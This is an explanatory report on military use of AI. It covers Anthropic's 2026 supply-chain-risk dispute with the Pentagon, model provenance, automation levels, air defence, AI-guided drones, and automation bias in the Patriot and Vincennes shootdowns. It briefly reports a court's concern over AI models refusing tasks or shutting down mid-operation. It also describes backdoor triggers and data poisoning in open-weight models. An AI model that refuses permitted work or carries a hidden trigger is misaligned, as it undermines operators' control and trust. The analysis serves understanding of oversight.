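US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described it as the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and could not see how the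 department was using the model.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department asked for the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance. The Pentagon held that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

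A raid in Venezuela added to the distrust. According to Defense One, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Anthropic officials had called the software company Palantir afterwards to ask whether Claude had played a part. Michael described this as "a whoa moment", when the department's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude being used in the raid.

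On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude. The department was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which the department formalised in March under two separate laws. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove Claude.

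OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI (2026) lists red lines that largely match Anthropic's: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. Because OpenAI runs the safety software itself, it appears to have more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over copies of Claude on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon therefore gained broader contractual rights but still depended on its supplier.

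In his memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence in court showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed copy, and the government dropped the claim. But a supplier still decides whether to release a new version and what it will and won't do. Two courts differed widely on how much weight to give that remaining control.

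In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law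 doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases. Every company that trains and updates a model for the Pentagon has the same kind of influence over it, whether the model is general or specialised.

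The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

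The Pentagon intended to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to a government lawyer cited in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which leaves room for other uses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports these remarks, along with Michael's complaint that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, but Michael may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter.

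The removal shows how dependent the Pentagon had become on Claude. It used the model to support operations in the Iran war after declaring the supplier a risk, and contractors had built the model into their own products. Those contractors may now have to find and report each use in their government work, and stop if the department tells them to. A specialised model might not have avoided this problem, because the company that trains a targeting model can also refuse to update it. A buyer is better protected if it holds the weights, has the legal right to modify them, and has already tested a replacement.

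### Most specialised language models begin as general ones

As the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic, the US Army announced Project Aria, an effort to develop and deploy AI models and tools for soldiers' "real operational problems". Several start-ups have a similar aim. Jason Rathje, who runs the public-sector division of one of them, webAI, told Defense One that military customers want "sovereignty", meaning control over the data, the model and the computers it runs on. Rathje has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Anthropic dispute gives customers good reason to want that control.

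These companies rarely build language models from scratch. Williams, the investor, says they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" and instead adapt open models for classified networks and local devices. Most of the military language models with published results were made the same way. EdgeRunner 20B began as gpt-oss-20b, Salute-LLM as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and both the third version of TRACLM and the French defence models as Mistral-7B. All three base models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, though usually not the training data.

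For language work, the choice between a specialised and a general model is partly false, because the specialised model gets its grammar, reasoning and most of its general knowledge from a general base model. It also inherits whatever personal data, errors and planted examples were in the original training material. Fine-tuning on well-documented military text doesn't reveal what the base model learned earlier, so it doesn't meet Khlaaf and colleagues' demand for traceability. Small detectors can come closer to meeting it, because an armed force can train one from scratch on images it has collected, although many developers build detectors from public vision models.

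Open weights make an army much less dependent on the developer for continued access to a model. The developer can't remotely withdraw a file that the army has already copied, and the army can keep running it for years. But the developer can stop publishing new versions, and the army's model will then fall behind.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading closed ones. An American or allied force that wants to build on an open model must choose between a stronger one from a rival country and a weaker one from a friendlier source. Running a Chinese model on a computer with no outside connection prevents it from sending data home, but the model could still have a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. If that phrase were three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and a million random tests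 would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. Researchers have better methods than random guessing, but passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that no trigger exists.

That risk matters more for a model that recommends targets than for one that reformats supply reports, because a person can check a reformatted report against the original. It applies to American models as well as Chinese ones, since an attacker could plant examples on web pages that an American developer collects.

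An armed force can also combine the two kinds of model in one system. A general model at headquarters can pass searches to a detector and calculations to a solver, while the detector aboard a drone can keep working if the drone loses its link. Each model then does the tasks it is better at, but the general model may still choose the wrong tool or misreport its output, so testers have to examine the whole system as well as its parts.

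An army that owns its training material and test questions can replace any base model it uses. The Army analysts who made TRACLM replaced theirs twice, using their own collection of Army documents and testing each new version with MilBench.

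## How authority is divided between operator and machine

After an armed force chooses a model, it must still decide which steps the machine may take alone and which need a person's approval.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for describing such arrangements comes from research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, listed ten ways for an operator and a computer to share a decision. Sheridan and others later reworded the list, roughly as follows:

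| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
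| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

The largest change in authority comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is distracted, undecided or cut off, a level 5 machine does nothing, while a level 6 machine goes ahead. Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. From level 7 up, the operator learns about an action only after the machine has taken it, if at all.

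A system can operate at a high level without sophisticated software. A landmine contains no computer but in effect operates at level 10, whereas the planning tools in DASH-2 belong at about level 3 because they left the choice to an officer.

### Four functions instead of one scale

A single automation level describes a whole job poorly, because a machine can do nearly all of one part and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The ten-level scale fits deciding best. The other three functions are rated from low automation, where a person does most of the work, to high.

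Take an imaginary system that protects a supply depot from small drones:

| Function | Machine | Operator | Automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Scans the sky with radar and points a camera at anything that moves | Rarely intervenes | High |
| Analysing it | Labels each object as a bird, a friendly drone or a hostile drone | Can open the camera picture, but usually reads only the label | High |
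| Deciding | Proposes launching an interceptor | Approves or rejects the launch | Medium (level 5) |
| Acting | Launches the interceptor and steers it | Can abort it in flight | High |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that a human approves every launch, although a critic would also be right to call the system highly automated. If the operator approves everything labeled "hostile drone", the depot will shoot down every friendly drone that the software mislabels, and the approval step only adds delay.

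If the army changes one setting so that the interceptor launches unless the operator objects within 15 seconds, the rating for deciding rises from level 5 to level 6 and the other three ratings stay the same. A buyer who asks only how autonomous the system is could easily miss this change.

The ratings describe a system better than they predict how people will perform with it. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question the model's predictive value and doubt that such scales help anyone design or run highly automated systems. Two engineers can agree that the depot system is at level 5 and still disagree about whether its operator will catch a mislabelled drone, which they would have to test with operators.

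### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers usually use simpler terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon can't attack a particular target until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself unless that person stops it. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6. A person is "out of the loop" if nobody can stop the attack.

In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, a defence analyst, gives an extreme example of the last arrangement. A crew would switch a warship's air defences to fully automatic, point the ship at enemy territory and get off. Navies have used automatic modes for decades, but with sailors present to turn them off. Scharre argues that the risk is vastly different without those sailors.

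Phrases like "human in the loop" don't specify how long the person has, what the person can see, or how much a single approval covers. One officer might approve one missile, while another might approve a rule under which the system attacks every fast, low-flying object for the next hour. Both have made a decision about using force, but the second could not have known what the system would hit. Some accounts of US policy also use the phrase "human in the loop", although the policy doesn't require one, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

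The phrases also do not cover software that acts before the weapon does. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that definitions which stop at the weapon miss the layer where the lethal decision is made. Suppose a program compares a hundred reports, picks one building and assigns a drone to it. The drone's pilot is in the loop, but knows nothing about the other 99 reports or why the program passed them over.

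A person can also have formal authority but contribute very little. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the US Army's Patriot air defence system. American air defences had to remain under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. According to Hawley, officials and developers confidently said they met this requirement even when that control amounted to little more than "a warm body" at the console.

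### Air defence

Air defence has the longest record of machines that can fire by themselves, mainly because there is so little time. Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 km away, flying straight at it at 1 km per second. The missile will arrive in 60 seconds. If the system needs 40 of them to confirm the track, work out an intercept, launch and reach the missile, the operator has 20. With $D$ for the detection distance, $v$ for the missile's speed and $t_s$ for the time the system needs, the operator has

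$$t_o = \frac{D}{v} - t_s$$

| Detection distance | Speed | Time to impact | Time for the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km | 1 km/s | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 45 km | 1 km/s | 45 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 60 km | 2 km/s | 30 seconds | None |

In the 20 seconds, the operator has to notice the alert, read the track, check for friendly aircraft and press the button. If four missiles arrive together and one operator handles them in turn, that leaves 5 seconds for each. Even instant approval comes too late to intercept the missile travelling at 2 km per second. A faster system might intercept it; otherwise, the defenders need to detect it further away.

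Automation can also give people more time. If better software cut the system's share of a 60-second window from 40 seconds to 25, the operator would have 35 seconds instead of 20. But the commander decides whether the operator gets to use the extra time, and may prefer to fire earlier.

The US Navy's Aegis, which protects warships, and the Army's Patriot, which protects sites on land, can divide the work in similar ways. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, set out their modes side by side:

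| What the machine does | Aegis | Patriot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows radar tracks for people to identify | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| Picks out threats and leaves firing to a person | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires at tracks that meet set conditions unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

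Aegis also has a Semi-Auto setting, which automates less of the preparation than Auto SM. Identification and firing are separate functions in both systems. A crew that lets the machine label tracks and then approves each shot is in the loop for firing, but it may be relying on a label that no person has checked.

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes watching a Navy crew fire at simulated targets in different Aegis modes. In manual mode, the crew took well under a minute from targeting a track to launching a missile. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Captain Galluch, who was in charge, considered manual control good enough against one or two missiles. But a watch of ten or twelve people might also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats, and could miss a missile coming from another direction.

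Even in Auto-Special, the crew controlled a key that cuts off power to the launchers. Nothing could fire until an officer turned the key to green, and the officer turned it back to red after each launch. In a final run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight. "On the loop" describes this arrangement poorly, because a person had to enable the automatic shot and could still cancel it afterwards. But a crew facing a dozen missiles would presumably leave the key on green, so a single turn would enable shots at every track that met the conditions.

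People exercise much of their control over Aegis long before an attack. Months before a deployment, the ship's officers and senior enlisted staff start writing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, and the captain approves them. The rules can, for example, let Aegis fire by itself at cruise missiles but require a person to fire at aircraft. Once in the region, the crew tests the rules with the launchers disabled to see whether any local traffic would trigger a rule. Only the captain, or someone the captain has authorized in writing, can activate the rules.

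In 2003, Patriot's operators could choose among a handful of modes, whose rules designers had written years before. Hawley says the automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. A contractor's engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Little else flies at that altitude, and in a nuclear war the defenders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly.

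The Army first instructed Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to handle each step, and crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

After Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled the units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific approval. This meant that a person at another headquarters had to approve the decision to fire. Ballistic missiles often arrive before such an approval could, so in Hawley's view the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Tight human control also doesn't guarantee good decisions. When the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, people made the decision to fire, not an automatic mode.

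### Drones that finish the approach alone

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera. Radio jamming can cut the link shortly before impact, when steering matters most. Last-stage guidance software on the drone takes over steering for the final approach. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it in the video and marks it. The software then follows the marked object from frame to frame and keeps the drone heading for it, with or without the link.

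Of the four functions, the pilot handles analysis and decision, while the machine takes over much of the action. Wood and colleagues distinguish this fallback from weapons that make the final choice of target themselves, such as anti-ship missiles that can pick out one vessel in a group. Litnarovych writes in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that the machine takes over for the last several hundred metres. At 100 km per hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link is down and a bus pulls up beside the target in that time, the pilot cannot see it or call off the attack.

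Use of this technology has grown fast. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it produced that year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Trench Art, a military news site, reports that AI guidance became widespread on short-range FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing ones in 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The scale of that increase is unclear without the starting number.

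The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). The report says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that one or two drones can do what previously took eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the gain as "three- or four-fold", which is near the bottom of what those ranges allow, from 3.5-fold (20% to 70%) to eightfold (10% to 80%).

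The drone counts don't add independent support. If each drone hits with probability $p$, one hit takes $1/p$ drones on average. That is 5 to 10 drones at the lower rates and fewer than 1.5 at the higher ones, so the counts and the hit rates may well be the same estimate in different units.

CSIS based its findings on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Both groups know the subject firsthand, but the manufacturers have a commercial interest in the guidance modules they sell, and interviews can't replace a count of launches and hits under similar conditions. Pilots may also save the better drones for clearer targets, which would raise those drones' hit rates.

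There is a further difficulty with the high figure. A drone has to reach the final stretch before last-stage guidance can help:

$$P(\text{hit}) = P(\text{reaches the final stretch}) \times P(\text{hit} \mid \text{reaches it})$$

If the enemy stops 40% of drones on the way, even perfect guidance can't raise the overall hit rate above 60%. A rate of 70 to 80% is therefore possible only if few drones fail earlier or the people interviewed counted only drones that got close. The improvement is probably real, because guidance that works without a link removes an obvious cause of misses, but its size is much less certain.

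Later figures have similar problems. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports a success rate above 80% for the Hornet, a longer-range attack drone, citing a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel would have trouble counting the drones that missed, though it has little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success. The Ukrainian ministry's own trials may provide better evidence, because testers can count every failure under fixed conditions. According to Defense Daily, each drone had to fly two kilometres and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away.

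A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the drone hit the right thing, because the guidance would work just as well on a tractor as on a tank. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot recalls a strike on what "appeared to be" a Russian tank 20 km away, which would have been impossible without AI guidance.

The pilot's part in choosing targets may also be shrinking. CSIS reports that the range of automatic target recognition increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. A soldier quoted by Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda says that the pilot may not see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square around it. A pilot who accepts the square still makes the decision, but the software has done the analysis, and the pilot can't check it without being able to make out the object.

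CSIS found in 2025 that no system in Ukraine carried out the entire process from finding a target to striking it on its own. This may no longer be true of the newest weapons. Janes, a defence publisher, describes the Hornet drone as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, with a range of more than 200 km. One defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months and that most strikes used AI guidance and targeting. A drone with these capabilities could strike a vehicle that no operator had chosen, but it is unclear from these accounts how often units use it that way.

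The distance matters because an operator's decision becomes less reliable as time passes. A choice made 18 seconds before impact is probably still sound, but one made 200 km away depends on nothing important changing during the flight. An expert interviewed in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warned that an error on such a flight could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians, and expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term.

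### Air combat

In air combat tests, engineers have let software fly full-size fighters with a pilot still in the cockpit. The X-62A is a US Air Force F-16 that can run experimental flight software. Software agents trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called this the first dogfight in the air between AI and a human pilot. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

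The pilots on board could switch the AI off. DARPA said in April 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme's 21 flights, so the flights tested whether such software could be revised safely as much as how well it fought.

An off switch is useful only if the pilot has time to reach it. Two aircraft closing head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour would cover 2,000 feet in just over a second. A pilot could stop an agent gradually drifting out of its permitted airspace, but probably not one that turned the wrong way when the aircraft were closest. Limits built into the software have to prevent that kind of collision.

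In 2025 the German company Helsing tested its Centaur software on a Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. Wood and colleagues report that Centaur had full control of flight and air-to-air combat against another Gripen flown by a human, while a pilot on board supervised. Saab described a narrower role in its June 2025 announcement, saying that Centaur flew the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire. By Saab's account, flying was highly automated, but the decision to shoot was at about level 4, because the software suggested firing and the pilot had to do it.

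This division is easier to maintain at the ranges Saab and Helsing were testing, where pilots fire at aircraft too far away to see. A long-range missile shot usually leaves more time for a decision than a dogfight does. The pilot still depends on the software's flying, because its manoeuvres determine which shots are available.

Helsing says that Centaur can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. This is a measure of how much simulated flying it does, and any mistakes in the simulator would be repeated throughout the training. The trial flights provide better evidence of its performance, but there have been few of them and the companies chose the conditions.

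Air forces also want uncrewed aircraft that accompany a human pilot, such as Boeing's Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kizilelma. No one would be on board to take over, and the supervising pilot would depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam. A pilot supervising four of these aircraft would also have to monitor them all while flying a fifth. The safety record of test flights with a pilot in the cockpit is therefore weak evidence of how well people could supervise these aircraft.

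### How the interface shapes a decision

Designers influence decisions through details that never appear in a description of who has authority, the most basic being what the screen displays. In the depot example, the operator might see only the words "hostile drone". A better screen would add the camera picture, the flight path and the time left to decide. An even better one would include the schedule of friendly drone flights, which comes from outside the classifier and can reveal its mistakes. The camera picture is less useful if the object is as blurred for the operator as it was for the software.

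The screen also needs to show which mode the system is in, since the same action can have different effects in different modes. In one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, an order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire.

The wording of a display also affects how operators decide. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text on US naval weapons, describes a ship defence system that shows operators a "recommend engage" display or, in automatic mode, fires by itself. An operator who reads "recommend engage" before seeing the track's speed, height and response to a friend-or-foe query starts with an answer and has to find reasons against it, instead of forming a judgement from the data.

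Preselection has a similar effect. Suppose the depot screen lists three responses: jam the drone, intercept it or wait. If the designer has preselected "intercept", the operator can launch by pressing Enter, but if "wait" is preselected, the operator has to change the selection first. The operator has the same authority and options in both designs, but people in a hurry often keep whatever is already selected.

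Silence needs a rule as well. In the missile example, the operator has 20 seconds. Suppose operators fail to decide in time in 30% of cases and are always right when they do decide. The system has labelled 100 tracks as missiles, but some are friendly aircraft:

| Actual tracks | If silence means "don't fire" | If silence means "fire" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 missiles, 10 aircraft | 27 missiles get through | 3 aircraft shot down |
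| 10 missiles, 90 aircraft | 3 missiles get through | 27 aircraft shot down |

The better default, like a detector's threshold, depends on how likely a track is to be a missile and how much harm each kind of error does. The automatic setting prevents far more harm during a major attack, but it does far more harm than it prevents on a quiet day with crowded skies.

The 30% affects how much the default matters, but not which default is better. If operators always decided in time, both settings would give the same result. This supports the Aegis practice of keeping separate rules for ordinary conditions and for attacks that would overwhelm the crew. It also shows the danger of leaving a system on a setting that suited an earlier war when conditions have changed.

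Drones with last-stage guidance also need a rule for what to do when the operator gives no command, because the pilot can't send one if the link is lost. A designer can make the drone continue its attack or break it off. The guidance is meant to let the drone continue, but this means that an enemy's jammer can remove the pilot's veto without stopping the drone.

Operators usually can't change these details once they have the equipment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a certification process that would let the military and Congress review design choices before the Pentagon awards a contract. That is the right time to review them, because a buyer who discovers the default after delivery has to pay for the change or train people to work around it.

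### Limiting the number of options

A designer can also remove options that the software rates as unsafe. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the person choosing in *Don't blame me*. Their 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone, a civilian task that needed no experience.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. In each, an alarm announced a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI had left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and the participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for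 the crash of the drone."

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. A designer could apparently reduce the options from six to two without making people feel less responsible.

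Cutting the options from six to two didn't improve decisions either, even though guessing would then have been right half the time instead of one time in six. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, so it was probably ruling out choices that people would have rejected anyway and leaving them the hard choice between the last plausible ones. Participants given only one action were faster and more accurate, as they were bound to be when the AI was always right.

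Participants rejected all the actions in only about 50 of roughly 2,800 decisions. Even the group shown one action, which they could only accept or reject, rejected it about 3% of the time. Faas and colleagues think rejections were rare because rejecting could not save the drone, so it was not a real choice. They also ask whether rules should require human oversight in such cases, since performance improved only when people had no meaningful choice left.

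The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted blame to the AI. The abstract says judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

Soldiers might respond differently because they are trained and could be investigated after a mistake. The closest military equivalent to the one-action screen is a weapon that proposes a single target and waits for its operator to approve it. That operator is in the loop, but may feel about as responsible as the participants who could only accept or reject an action.

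People can also feel responsible for outcomes they do not control. No participant could have prevented the final crash, but those with several options felt more responsible for it than those with one. A manufacturer could produce the same feeling by adding a second, useless button to an approval screen. To find out whether operators have real control, testers would have to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the operators stop.

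## When operators trust machine advice too much or too little

An operator can misuse machine advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Calibrated trust lies between them and means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability in the situation warrants. Researchers have used the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to illustrate automation bias, and the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner to illustrate algorithm aversion. The official investigations support the Patriot example much better than the Vincennes one.

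### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. That night the screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at the battery. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

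The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found many contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.
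- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew.
- The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

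The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, indicates that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

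Patriot crews had good reason to trust the computer against ballistic missiles. Their units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If, for example, the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all missile alerts would have been wrong. With 900 real missiles and the same number of sorties, fewer than one alert in 200 would have been wrong. The crews' training suited a war more like the second case. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

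### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes was an Aegis cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing about 290 people. The ship's computers recorded what the sensors had measured, and US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the recordings with what the crew reported:

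| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF code | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Altitude in the last minute | Rising from about 11,000 feet to 13,000 | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Up to 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | Not something Aegis could determine | F-14 fighter |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and was reading IFF codes on a separate device. The device kept receiving signals from the area where the operator had first pointed it, while the airliner flew on towards the ship. Investigators think it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code matched one Iranian F-14s were known to use, so the operator announced an F-14. A colleague then typed that label onto the ship's large display,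 so the "F-14" that others saw on an Aegis screen had come from a person.

The large display couldn't show altitude, so officers had to check it on a small console readout. The captain's main adviser on air threats had one within view but accepted the shouted reports of a descent without looking. Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor making those reports, already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

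The crew had chances to catch the mistake. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the schedule crossed a time zone and the flight was late. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time, one of the ship's guns jammed and the ship turned so hard that books fell off the desks.

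The crew's version also became the first public account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. But the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Later accounts have introduced a different error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. But Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system had accurate measurements from which a person might have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner, but most of the people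 who mattered misread them or didn't look. Algorithm aversion is a poor description of this, especially since they also put too much faith in another machine reading, the stray military code.

It remains unclear whether the right data would have changed the outcome. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings.

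### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to switch

Shootdowns are too rare and too varied to show how often people misplace their trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

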